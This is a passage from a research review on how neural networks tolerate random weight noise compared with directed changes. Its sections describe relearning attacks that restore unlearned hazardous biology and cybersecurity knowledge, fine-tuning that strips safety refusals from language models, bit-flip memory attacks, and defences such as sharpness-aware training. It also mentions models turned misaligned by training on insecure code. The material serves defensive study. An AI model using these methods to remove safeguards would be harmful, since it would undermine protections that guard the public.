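| Weight noise | 3.11 | 3.52 | 3.30 | 5.18 |

Models trained with weight noise tolerated noise best and forgot least when fine-tuning moved the weights far. Chen and colleagues conclude that reducing the damage from noise directly reduces forgetting. But when fine-tuning moved the weights less far, models trained with SAM forgot less, although they tolerated noise less well. The same happened when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on mathematics and on a different collection of web text.

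The dropout results fit the conclusion even less well. Weak dropout and SAM tolerated noise about equally, yet after the shorter move on code the loss was 7.05 with weak dropout and 3.21 with SAM. Weak dropout also made the model more tolerant of noise than AdamW did, but more fragile to fine-tuning on code. Two networks that tolerate the same noise can therefore respond very differently to a directed change, and the difference seems to depend on how training produced the tolerance.

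The table also shows that fine-tuning can do more harm than noise of the same length. The longer fine-tuning move on code changed each weight by only a hundredth as much as the noise did, but raised the loss more for all five models. Weight-noise training reduced both kinds of damage, but the damage from noise was still not a reliable upper limit on forgetting.

### Training against a nearby bad point

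Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) offers a possible mechanism for this view. Each training step first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then calculates an update that would lower the loss from there and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss rises slowly. If low curvature protects a network, SAM should improve its tolerance of both noise and fine-tuning.

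Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that language models with 20 to 150 million weights forgot less during fine-tuning when pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) than with AdamW. They compared models that had learned the new data equally well, which is fairer than comparing models whose weights had moved equally far. In a 60-million-weight model, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on the original text by about 0.5 after AdamW pretraining but only 0.1 after SAM. The SAM models also degraded less when the researchers added random noise to their weights or stored each weight with only four bits.

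Watts and colleagues also tested two simpler changes, taking larger training steps and shortening the final phase in which the steps shrink. Each made models more tolerant of noise and less forgetful, even at settings where it slightly worsened the original model. Neither change involves training against a chosen bad direction, as SAM does, so SAM is not the only way to improve both kinds of tolerance.

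They also measured curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights. If flatness explained the reduced forgetting, the quadratic formula for a small step would require this curvature to be lower in the SAM models, and it was. The formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, particularly when the weights moved far, so the lower curvature reduced only a rough upper limit on the damage.

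SAM roughly doubles the computation for each training step, so Watts and colleagues used it only for the last stage of training a model with a billion weights. Using SAM this way reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems, 22% on another and 35% on general instructions. SAM did not help after fine-tuning on text about music, although that had been one of its most successful cases in the small models. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model's average test score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary model.

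This resembles the risk-averse forest designs, which gave up a little average yield to avoid most of the largest fires. The ordinary small models also became more fragile to fine-tuning as they trained for longer and their loss fell, which parallels HOT's claim about tuning. Beyond a certain point, models with lower original loss often performed worse after fine-tuning. The SAM models did not show this over the range that Watts and colleagues tested, even when compared at the same original loss. Closer tuning may therefore make neural networks more fragile too, but in these experiments a different training method avoided much of that fragility while giving up little.

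How far SAM's success supports the view depends on whether SAM lowers average or worst curvature. Lowering the worst curvature enough also protects against noise, but the view depends on the reverse, that protecting against noise lowers the worst curvature, and this doesn't follow. In practice, SAM calculates its bad step from a small batch of examples, and the step's direction changes from batch to batch. Watts and colleagues cite theory suggesting that SAM lowers average curvature when each batch contains one example, and worst curvature when it contains all the data. They used small batches and expected SAM to lower mainly average curvature.

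### Small noise and large noise

Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, compared SAM with weight-noise training because analog chips, which could run neural networks with less energy than digital ones, store weights imprecisely. They trained networks to sort photographs into 100 classes, then added random noise in proportion to the largest weight in each part of the network. Scaling the noise this way prevents a network from appearing more tolerant just because its weights are larger. The table shows accuracy at the best setting of each method.

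| Noise during the test | Ordinary training | Weight-noise training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| 2% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| 3% | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| 5% | 56.2% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| 7% | 47.1% | 61.4% | 53.6% |

SAM worked best against small noise, but weight-noise training was clearly better against large noise. Lengthening SAM's step towards higher loss didn't help. At the longest setting, accuracy was only 72% without noise and 19% with 7% noise. Jacobson and colleagues think this happens because, early in training, a long step quickly pushes the network into a flat region, where the slopes are so small that training nearly stops before the loss gets low. Starting with no perturbation and gradually increasing it raised accuracy under 7% noise to 60% for SAM and 65% for weight-noise training.

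They also found that the best training noise was larger than the test noise. For example, a network tested with 5% noise did best after training with 6%. In simulations of two types of memory chip, SAM did better on the precise type, while weight-noise training did better on the imprecise one.

The study tested only random noise, so it doesn't show whether training with weight noise protects against directed changes. It found that training against a short directed step can improve tolerance of small random changes. The advantage doesn't extend to large ones, perhaps because the curvature near a minimum is a poor guide to the loss further away.

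### Targeted errors in memory

Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, tested a more extreme kind of directed change. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and flipping a single bit can turn 0.002 into about 7 × 10³⁵. An attacker can sometimes cause such errors by repeatedly reading nearby rows of memory until the electrical disturbance flips a bit. The attack in this study searches for the bits that do the most damage when flipped.

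Pranto and colleagues' defence adds a penalty to the training loss, based on an estimate of the Hessian's trace. It therefore targets average curvature, which also determines the mean damage from small random noise. On a task with 1,000 image classes, an attacker had to flip 13 bits to reduce an ordinary ResNet-18 network to guessing, but 31 after the new training. For the larger ResNet-50, the number rose from 11 to 29. Pranto and colleagues note that practical attacks on secure memory can usually flip fewer than 10 to 20 bits, so the difference could matter.

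This is some of the best evidence for the view, because a penalty on average curvature made a directed attack harder. But the networks were still very fragile to chosen errors. Flipping 29 bits was enough to destroy the accuracy of ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights.

Other methods for finding flat minima hardly helped. In a small network for reading digits, Pranto and colleagues counted the weights in which flipping a single bit could reduce accuracy by more than 10%. These made up 48.3% of the weights after ordinary training, 48.6% after SAM and 38.8% after their own method. SAM also hadn't lowered the trace in that network, so its result is consistent with the idea that a lower trace protects against bit flips.

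It is less clear why a lower trace should protect against these errors. A flipped bit can move a weight so far that the curvature at the weight's original value no longer describes the loss. The penalty may have protected the networks partly by changing something else, such as how much the output depends on a few weights in the last layers. In several of the networks, most of the improvement occurred in those layers.

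### Making unlearning and safety training last

Developers sometimes train a language model to lose dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning, but the knowledge often returns after fine-tuning on a few examples of it. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) treat unlearning as a contest between the developer and an attacker who changes the weights. They combined a standard unlearning method with either SAM or random weight noise, so that the model would fail to recall the knowledge even when its weights moved slightly.

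The main test used a model with 7 billion weights and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. An attacker fine-tuned the model on 20 or 60 examples of the removed material, going through them once or three times. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly, so lower numbers mean the unlearning lasted better.

| Unlearning method | Before the attack | 20 examples, once | 20 examples, three times | 60 examples, once |
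|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| With weight noise | 26% | 35% | 58% | 59% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |

Here the researchers trained against random changes and tested against directed ones, as a test of this view requires. Weight noise roughly halved the knowledge recovered in the lightest attack, from 17 percentage points to 9. But this protection faded quickly as the attacker kept training. After three passes through the same examples, the attacker recovered 32 points, compared with 37 without the noise and 15 with SAM.

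Both additions slightly lowered the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge, from 44% to 41% with noise and 42% with SAM. SAM gave little protection when its perturbation was too small and interfered with the unlearning when it was too large. A better noise level might narrow the gap between the two methods, since Jacobson and colleagues found that results with weight noise depend heavily on it.

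SAM has an advantage in this setting because its bad step resembles the attack. The bad step is the small change that would best restore the forgotten knowledge, and the attacker's fine-tuning searches for much the same change. Fine-tuning on data other than the forgotten examples can also bring back removed knowledge by accident. Fan and colleagues tried news, mathematics problems and film reviews, and SAM made the unlearning last longer in each case.

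Both SAM and weight noise also stopped an attack that used specially chosen prompts and did not change the weights. In *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) suggest why training on altered weights might help with altered inputs. A network multiplies each input by a weight, so raising the input by 10% changes the product as much as raising the weight by 10%. They found that multiplying weights by random factors during training helped image networks handle blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures. Those corruptions were not attacks, so this only partly explains the prompt result.

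Safety training faces the same problem as unlearning, because fine-tuning on harmful examples can quickly undo it. *Antibody* (2026) proposes training a model to be safe while keeping its loss on harmful examples flat, so that an attacker has little slope to follow and each step of harmful training achieves less. A wide basin has a different purpose, which is to keep good behaviour intact when the weights move. *Antibody* uses flatness in the directions an attacker would take, which a test with random noise would hardly measure.

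*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning systematically moves the weights in non-random directions. If the directions were effectively random, average flatness would be enough protection.

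## The view that tolerance of weight noise says little about directed changes

The main evidence against relying on random-noise tests is that some language models keep refusing harmful requests after large random changes to their weights, but stop refusing after a little training.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. They picked a random direction and scaled it so that every layer changed by the same fraction of its size. They moved the weights along this direction in 20 steps, up to half the weights' length either way. At each step, they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse.

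Small random changes to the weights left every model about as safe as before, but with larger changes, refusals stopped abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the region where safety holds a "safety basin". After a random change a quarter as long as the weight vector, Llama-2 no longer refused to explain how to spread computer viruses but still solved a simple sum, so the drop at the basin's edge does not simply mean that noise had destroyed the model's language. After an equally long change in the opposite direction, it refused but could no longer do the sum.

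The flat region surprised Peng and colleagues, because fine-tuning undoes safety training so easily that safe models had seemed to sit at a sharp point. Training on harmful data quickly removed the models' safe behaviour, while adding safe examples to the same data largely preserved it. In the plots for Llama-2, the harmful training moves the model out of the basin and the mixed training leaves it inside. Peng and colleagues had to plot along the directions in which fine-tuning had moved the weights, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to fine-tuning's path and would barely show it.

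They also scored each model's basin by averaging its safety over random changes of up to half the weights' length. Llama-2 scored 85 out of 100 and Vicuna 73. After identical harmful training, Llama-2 answered fewer harmful requests than Vicuna, as the scores predicted, but the difference was only 1 to 4 percentage points, and both models answered at least 85% of the requests. A high score therefore did not mean that a model would stay safe, and two models are too few to show whether the ranking would hold in general.

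### Why one study found a flat floor for ability and the other did not

Peng and colleagues thought the basin was unique to safety. In their tests of general ability, performance peaked near the original weights and declined gradually. Chen and colleagues, whose own basins had flat floors, attribute the difference to scoring. They marked written answers right or wrong, whereas Peng and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to answers.

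Scoring may not be the whole explanation, since a multiple-choice test that takes the model's most probable option as its answer also marks it right or wrong. The earlier evidence on ability was also limited to one model, one random direction and three subjects. In two of those subjects, the score was slightly higher at some distance from the original weights than at the weights themselves. Chance could produce such increases. For example, a model that gets 30% right on a 100-question test has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

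The size of the steps could also matter. Each step changed the weights by about 5% of the weight vector's length. If a typical weight is about 0.02, that amounts to noise of 0.001 per weight. The flat floor that Chen and colleagues found for general knowledge extends to 0.0015, so it would cover only one or two of these steps on either side.

Finally, refusals may survive more noise because the model is more certain of them. This would fit Chen and colleagues' observation that easier tests tend to have wider basins. Scoring the same noisy models both ways would show how much of the difference comes from the scoring method.

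### Moving along the directions of fine-tuning

To compare fine-tuning with noise, Chen and colleagues took the changes that fine-tuning had made to Qwen2.5-7B's weights and rescaled them to the same length as the random changes. In the direction of a version that the model's developers had trained further on data similar to the original, safety held about as far as it did under noise. The basin was narrower and its sides were steeper in the direction learned from Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions, which differs more from the original data. In the direction learned from harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while other abilities survived.

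How far training moves the weights is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. The developers' version is a distance of 152 from the original model and the Alpaca version only 3.14, but the Alpaca version moved in the more damaging direction.

The stretching limits what we can learn from these curves about real fine-tuning. The smallest noise in Chen and colleagues' table of raw scores, 0.0005 on each weight, has a total length of about 44, or 14 times the distance that Alpaca training moved the model. Most of the Alpaca curve therefore describes models that the training never produced. The curve shows that the direction matters, but not how much safety the model lost in practice.

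Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast with two sets of answers to the same programming requests, one with secure code and the other with hidden security flaws. The model kept its general knowledge about equally far along the directions for both sets, but safety failed much sooner along the insecure one. They offer this as an explanation for a result by Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on insecure code made it give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In their explanation, the model leaves the basin for safety but stays inside the basin for ability.

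Other groups have also found that the basin's width depends on direction. *AsFT* (2025) reports that a model's weights can move far in the direction associated with its safety training without making it unsafe, but only a short way in the direction of harmful updates. In *LoX* (2025), a version of Llama-2 sits in a narrow safe valley, and harmless fine-tuning can move it out. Pushing the weights further in a direction derived from safety training moved the model to a flatter area, where the same fine-tuning left it safe.

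### Random noise against a directed update

The clearest numerical contrast comes from unlearning. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that mapped the basins, compared several ways of changing a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. They tested each altered model with multiple-choice questions on hazardous cybersecurity, the knowledge to be removed, and on general knowledge. They then briefly trained each one on data it was supposed to retain and repeated the cybersecurity questions.

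| Change to the weights | Length of change | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.3% | 78.8% | 58.1% |
| Smaller random noise | 202 | 58.2% | 77.8% | 55.7% |
| Larger random noise | 404 | 56.2% | 74.0% | 53.5% |
| Standard unlearning update | 26 | 47.9% | 78.2% | 55.2% |
| Removing chosen weights | 443 | 42.9% | 66.8% | 41.7% |

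The unlearning update was a fifteenth as long as the larger noise, but it reduced hazardous knowledge by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the noise. The update barely affected general knowledge, while the noise harmed general knowledge more than hazardous knowledge.

The noise test used a single random draw and changed only the MLP layers, which process each word's signals separately. It left out the attention layers, which combine information across words. The unlearning update changed only three MLP matrices. Those matrices may matter more than the others, which could explain why the update did more damage.

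However, the noise also reached the three matrices that the update changed. The model has 48 layers, each with three equally large MLP matrices, so those three contain 1/48 of the noisy weights. In them alone, the larger noise had a length of about 404/√48, or 58. That is more than twice the length of the update, and the noise changed other weights too, but it did only a fifth as much damage to hazardous knowledge. The direction of the update must account for most of the difference.

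Brief retraining on material the model was meant to keep undid most of the update, restoring 7.3 of the 10.4 lost points. In Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, the same unlearning method lowered accuracy from 44.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and retraining raised it to 42.4%. Since the retraining data did not teach the hazardous material, much of that knowledge must have remained in the weights, though the model had stopped using it.

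Retraining did not raise the noisy models' scores. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue that the noise had removed almost nothing that retraining could restore, so the result is not evidence that noise removes knowledge more permanently.

Their own method, in the table's last row, zeroes weights whose incoming signals are stronger for the hazardous material than for the rest. The total change was only about 10% longer than the larger noise, but it removed 15.4 points of hazardous knowledge, and retraining did not bring them back. The method also lowered general knowledge by 12 points. The hazardous knowledge may have stayed out because training changes a weight in proportion to the signal entering it, so harmless data hardly affects weights that receive little signal from it. This protection weakens if the retraining data includes the removed material.

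Directed changes differ from one another as well as from noise. In 30 unlearned versions of two smaller models, the distance the weights had moved correlated only weakly with how much of the unlearned knowledge was recovered (rank correlation −0.36). A score based on which weights had moved correlated much more strongly (−0.78).

### Ordinary fine-tuning is not an attack

Someone who uses noise tests could accept all of these results, because the tests are meant to measure average damage rather than damage that somebody chose. Harmful training and unlearning both target the behaviour that the researchers then measure. A developer may only want to know whether a model will survive imprecise hardware or a customer's harmless fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning can move a model much further without harm because it does not follow the worst direction. They also expect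 larger models to need shorter moves to learn a new task, though this rests on the theory of extremely wide networks. The noise-trained models that forgot less during fine-tuning give their argument some support.

The reply is right about what a noise test measures, but it is less convincing about ordinary fine-tuning, which can do serious damage without following the worst direction. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned safe models on harmless examples. After 100 examples, models that had answered almost no harmful requests answered up to 85.7% of them. Random examples did about as much damage as those whose updates conflicted most with safety, and so did those whose updates conflicted least. Training on another task was enough to damage safety, even though the weight changes were not chosen for their effect on it.

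#### Flat in the worst direction, and still fragile

Guo and colleagues also measured how sharply the models' refusals depended on the weights. They used the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, computed from the gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. Safety training had reduced this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. By this measure, the models were flat even in the worst direction before fine-tuning broke them, so averaging over directions cannot fully explain their fragility.

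A model can become much flatter without becoming much safer. Suppose one weight equals the log-odds of a refusal. The model refuses with a probability of 90% when the weight is 2.2, and 99% when it is 4.6. The slope of the log-probability of refusal is one minus the probability, so its square falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. But the distance to the point where the model refuses half the time only roughly doubles, from 2.2 to 4.6. Part of the flattening that Guo and colleagues measured may similarly reflect greater confidence in refusals.

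After fine-tuning, the largest eigenvalue for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one MLP matrix of the last layer. In a comparison model trained on science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold, and accuracy on those questions fell by about 10%. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly disrupts the last steps that turn a recognized harmful request into a refusal. The internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. Adding a fixed, refusal-style opening cut the rate of harmful answers by 50% without changing the weights, and a few safety examples restored refusals. As with unlearning, fine-tuning largely changed how the model used its knowledge rather than removing it.

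#### How harmless training finds the sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers a theory of why harmless training can do this. It assumes that safety depends on a few sensitive directions. If a model with 7.6 billion weights had 100 such directions, a random step of length 260, about the width of Qwen2.5-7B's basin, would move it only 0.03 along them. The Alpaca fine-tuning, with a length of 3.14, would move it as far along them if 1% of that length lay in those directions.

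Training might seem unlikely to do even that if its first step is perpendicular to all of them. But the slope of the loss changes as the weights move, and the theory assumes that this change pushes the weights towards the sensitive directions. If the push produces a constant acceleration *γ*, the weights drift ½*γt*² into those directions after training for a time *t*. With curvature *λ*, the loss of safety is then

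½*λ*(½*γt*²)² = *λγ*²*t*⁴/8.

Doubling the training time would make the loss 16 times as large. Safety could therefore seem intact early in training and fail soon afterwards.

The fourth-power law applies only early in training and only if the assumed push exists. It also treats the sensitive directions as sharply curved from the start. Guo and colleagues agree that safety depends on relatively few directions, but they found that these directions were much flatter after safety training and that sharpness returned in the last layers during fine-tuning. A formula with a fixed *λ* would not capture that change.

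Guo and colleagues also tried to limit the sharpening with a variant of SAM and with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Both methods reduced the damage from fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless data, but they protected the models less as the amount of data grew.

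## Does training for noise tolerance create fragility or leave it in place?

The closest parallel to HOT in a neural network would be if training with weight noise made the network more fragile to directed changes. Directed changes also do more damage than random ones in networks trained without weight noise, so a test has to compare networks trained with different amounts of it.

### Three hypotheses

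Suppose an ordinary network fails when its weights change by 2% of their length in a random direction, or by 0.01% in a directed one. Suppose also that weight-noise training raises its tolerance of random changes to 8%. The training is protective if tolerance of directed changes also rises, neutral if it stays the same and harmful if it falls. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Network | Random change tolerated | Directed change tolerated | Ratio |
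|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2% | 0.01% | 200 |
| Noise training, protective | 8% | 0.02% | 400 |
| Noise training, neutral | 8% | 0.01% | 800 |
| Noise training, harmful | 8% | 0.005% | 1,600 |

Noise training widens the gap in all three cases, even when it makes directed attacks harder, so reporting only the ratio isn't enough to distinguish the hypotheses.

### How noise training could do harm

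Small random noise in the weights raises the loss, on average, in proportion to the total curvature, so weight-noise training favors a lower total, however the curvature is distributed across directions. Suppose a network has a million directions with a curvature of 0.0001 each, a total of 100. Training would favor a change, if one were available, that left one direction with a curvature of 50 and the rest with none. With noise of 0.01 on each weight, the mean rise in the loss would fall from 0.005 to 0.0025. But the worst step of length 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.25 instead of 0.0000005.

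Training doesn't favor this exchange over halving every curvature, which would reduce the effect of noise just as much. It would concentrate the curvature only if that were the easiest or only way to lower the total while the network still did its task. HOT's argument similarly depends on a scarce resource, and a network with many spare weights may not face such a shortage.

The exchange also has a limit, because the largest curvature can't exceed the total if no curvature is negative. If a network's curvature totals 100 and one direction has 50 of it, the total can't fall to 40 unless that direction becomes flatter. Trained networks concentrate their curvature in few directions, so they have less room for the exchange than the network in the example.

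Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, measured both quantities and found evidence against the exchange. At each step, their method computes one update with random noise added to the weights and another with the same noise subtracted, then averages the two. Averaging cancels the effects of the slope and leaves a clearer signal about curvature. They fine-tuned an image network on six data sets. Compared with networks trained by several versions of SAM, theirs had 15.8% lower total curvature and a 9.7% smaller largest eigenvalue.

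The 15.8% is an average over the data sets, measured against the best rival on each. Against ordinary training, total curvature fell by about 43% on average. Worst and average curvature both fell, which is the protective pattern, but if the figure for the largest eigenvalue uses the same rivals, the ratio of worst to average rose by about 7%. The result is notable because SAM, unlike noise training, targets bad directions, and *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that SAM can lower the largest eigenvalue.

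The result comes from a refined form of noise training. Plain weight noise lowered the total curvature less and barely improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not attack their networks, so the measurements describe only very small steps.

The closest thing to evidence that training for noise tolerance creates fragility comes from Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, where training with weak dropout made a model more tolerant of weight noise but more fragile to fine-tuning on code. However, dropout adds noise to the signals inside the network, not to its weights, and training with weight noise in the same experiments reduced the damage from both weight noise and fine-tuning.

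### Training on random errors and testing on chosen ones

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) ran one of the most direct tests in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*. They trained image networks with eight-bit weights and kept every weight within a narrow range, a technique called clipping. They trained some of the clipped networks with random bit errors and others with bit errors chosen to do damage. The table shows how often the networks were wrong after an attacker flipped a given number of bits, in the worst of 80 attempts.

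| Task and number of chosen bit flips | Clipping only | With random errors in training | With chosen errors in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Digits, 80 | 85% | 10% | 12% |
| Digits, 160 | 89% | 70% | 28% |
| Photographs, none | 5.3% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Photographs, 160 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Photographs, 320 | 61% | 34% | 26% |
| Photographs, 640 | 84% | 80% | 77% |
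| Harder photographs, none | 37% | 42% | 38% |
| Harder photographs, 80 | 54% | 58% | 53% |
| Harder photographs, 160 | 83% | 77% | 61% |

On the digits and the easier photographs, training on random errors made chosen errors much less damaging and hardly changed the error rate without an attack, which supports the protective hypothesis. On the harder photographs, the network trained on random errors had a higher error rate after 80 flips than the network with clipping only, but its error rate was already higher before the attack. The flips added 16 percentage points to its error rate and 17 to the other network's, so this isn't evidence that the training made the network more fragile.

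Clipping gave more protection than the random errors did. Without clipping, 160 flips raised the error rate on the easier photographs to 91%. Stutz and colleagues think clipping works by making the network rely on more weights, so that its output doesn't depend too much on any small group of them.

They were surprised that random errors helped, because training on randomly altered images generally does not protect a network against images altered by an attacker. They attribute the benefit to the amount of noise. On the easier photographs, training flipped 2% of all bits, or about 880,000, while the attacker flipped at most 640.

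A rough calculation supports this. About 110,000 of the random flips hit a weight's most significant bit, the one that changes the weight most. If each flip is equally likely to help or harm, they largely cancel and leave a net effect of about √110,000, or 332, harmful flips. Since an attacker's flips all do harm, the noise in training pushed the network about as far in a harmful direction as 320 chosen flips would. This may be why the protection was large at 320 flips and nearly gone at 640. The estimate treats all weights as equally important, but an attacker picks the ones that matter most.

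By this reasoning, noise training could protect against short directed changes and make no difference against longer ones. Noise of 0.01 on each weight typically moves a network only 0.01 along any one direction, however large the total noise is. But the protection can sometimes extend further. The GPT-2 model that Chen and colleagues trained with this much noise forgot less even when fine-tuning moved its weights about 400 times that distance, perhaps because fine-tuning does not follow the worst direction.

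### When the average improves and the worst case does not

Research on compute-in-memory chips, which store weights imprecisely, gives some support to the neutral hypothesis. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that noise training cut the average accuracy loss on a photograph task from 76.44% to 0.45%.

In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for the worst combination of errors on such chips. They kept each weight's error within the small range that the chip's own checks allow, and still found combinations that made networks wrong almost every time. Averages over 100,000 random trials looked stable but missed these failures by a wide margin. They also report that methods which improve average accuracy can do surprisingly little for the worst case.

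That summary does not single out noise training. An error rate near 100% can also hide an improvement. If one network fails completely at an error of 1% per weight and another at 2%, a test at 3% makes them look equally fragile. A better measure is the smallest weight error that makes each network fail.

Qin and colleagues also propose a form of weight-noise training that caps unusually large positive noise values. It raises the accuracy a network meets or exceeds in 99% of random trials. This is useful for a manufacturer, but even the worst 1% of random errors may be far milder than errors chosen by an attacker.

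### Tradeoffs measured on inputs

Earlier tests that changed a network's inputs instead of its weights had found tradeoffs between kinds of robustness. Yin and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random noise in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). The networks coped better with corruptions that affect fine detail, such as noise and blur, but worse with fog and changes in contrast, which affect the broad pattern of light and dark. This resembles HOT because preparing for one kind of disturbance made another more damaging, although neither kind was targeted.

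Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied several types of directed change, such as altering every pixel slightly or altering a few pixels more. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to one type must reduce robustness to another, and they found similar tradeoffs in trained image networks.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found a tradeoff between robustness to ordinary corruptions and robustness to directed attacks. They added a term to the training loss to raise or lower class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit in the network responds to one class of image than to the others. Lowering selectivity raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17% but made the network more vulnerable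 to attacks. Raising it had the opposite effects.

Their experiment shows that one property of a network can help on average and hurt in the worst case. They did not produce this tradeoff by training on noise, but they found that training on randomly altered images slightly lowers selectivity. Training a network to tolerate ordinary corruptions might therefore make it more fragile to attacks, unless the training's other effects outweigh the loss of selectivity.

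Later results are mixed. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), training against small changes to the weights made networks somewhat more robust to attacks on their inputs, while training against large changes made them much less robust. The paper suggests that a network has limited capacity, so strengthening one defence leaves less for the other. That capacity would be the scarce resource that HOT requires. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports that noisy training images can improve results on clean, corrupted and unfamiliar images, so training with noise doesn't always involve a trade-off between them.

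This evidence does not settle how training with weight noise affects a network's tolerance of directed weight changes. Fog differs from pixel noise in ways that may have no counterpart among weights. The bit-error results also show that training on random changes can protect weights against directed ones, although it generally fails to do this for inputs.

### Does longer training make networks more fragile?

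A network's tolerance of noise can also change when nobody trains for it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then either added a fixed amount of random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models with a fixed step size. The longer a model had trained, the more either change damaged its predictions of ordinary web text.

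At first, longer training improved a model more than it increased the damage from altering it. Eventually the damage grew faster than the improvement, so further training made the altered model worse overall. The same happened in OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning on conversations, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion.

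A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength *s* removes *s*² from the loss, but noise can now disturb the weights that carry the pattern, which adds 2*dγ*²*s*, where *d* is the width of the network and *γ* is the noise on each weight. With *d* = 100 and *γ* = 0.1, the added loss is 2*s*. Learning a pattern of strength 3 lowers the noisy network's loss by 9 − 6 = 3. Learning one of strength 1 raises it by 2 − 1 = 1, even though it would lower the loss without noise.

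This resembles HOT's general claim more than the claim about noise training. As training continues, the network fits its data more closely, but each weaker pattern it learns improves performance less relative to the sensitivity it adds. Tolerance of noise and tolerance of fine-tuning also fell together, which would be unexpected if greater noise tolerance generally made directed changes more harmful. But Springer and colleagues varied the length of training rather than the noise in it, so their results don't directly test the effect of noise training.

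Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partly agree in *The Butterfly Effect*. They made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They measured how different the copies had become, for instance by checking whether the loss rose on the straight line between their weights. More pretraining made language models less stable in some cases. However, two copies can move apart and still perform equally well, so the difference between them doesn't measure damage.

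Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend, with basins gradually widening during pretraining, and suggest that very long training may protect a model from later damage. The results may conflict partly because Chen and colleagues score models by counting right and wrong answers, while Springer and colleagues use the probabilities a model gives to the correct text.

Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of 60% early in training and 95% later. If noise lowers these to 48% and 72%, the loss rises by 0.22 in the early model and 0.28 in the later one. The later model is more fragile as measured by the increase in loss, but it still picks the right answer, while the early model now picks the wrong one.

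Model size may matter too. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion training tokens, or roughly 2,500 for each weight. A version with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but it would need about 17.5 trillion to reach the same ratio. If the decline depends on that ratio, the larger model had not trained for long enough to show it.

A third possibility is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps and usually shrinks towards the end of training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to this shrinking, which lets the model settle into a sharper region. That fits what Watts and colleagues found, that larger steps and a shorter final phase reduce forgetting. The public OLMo-1B versions come from different points in one run, so they differ in learning rate as well as training length. Springer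 and colleagues avoided different final learning rates in their small models by shrinking every model's rate to zero, although the longer runs still spent more steps at low rates.

Results from image networks hint that the decline is avoidable. Jacobson and colleagues found that during ordinary training, accuracy under 5% weight noise peaked and then fell, while accuracy without noise kept improving. A moderate amount of SAM delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With strong enough weight noise in training, accuracy under noise levelled off instead of falling, even when training continued for longer. We don't know whether tolerance of directed changes followed the same course.

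### Why flatness is hard to compare

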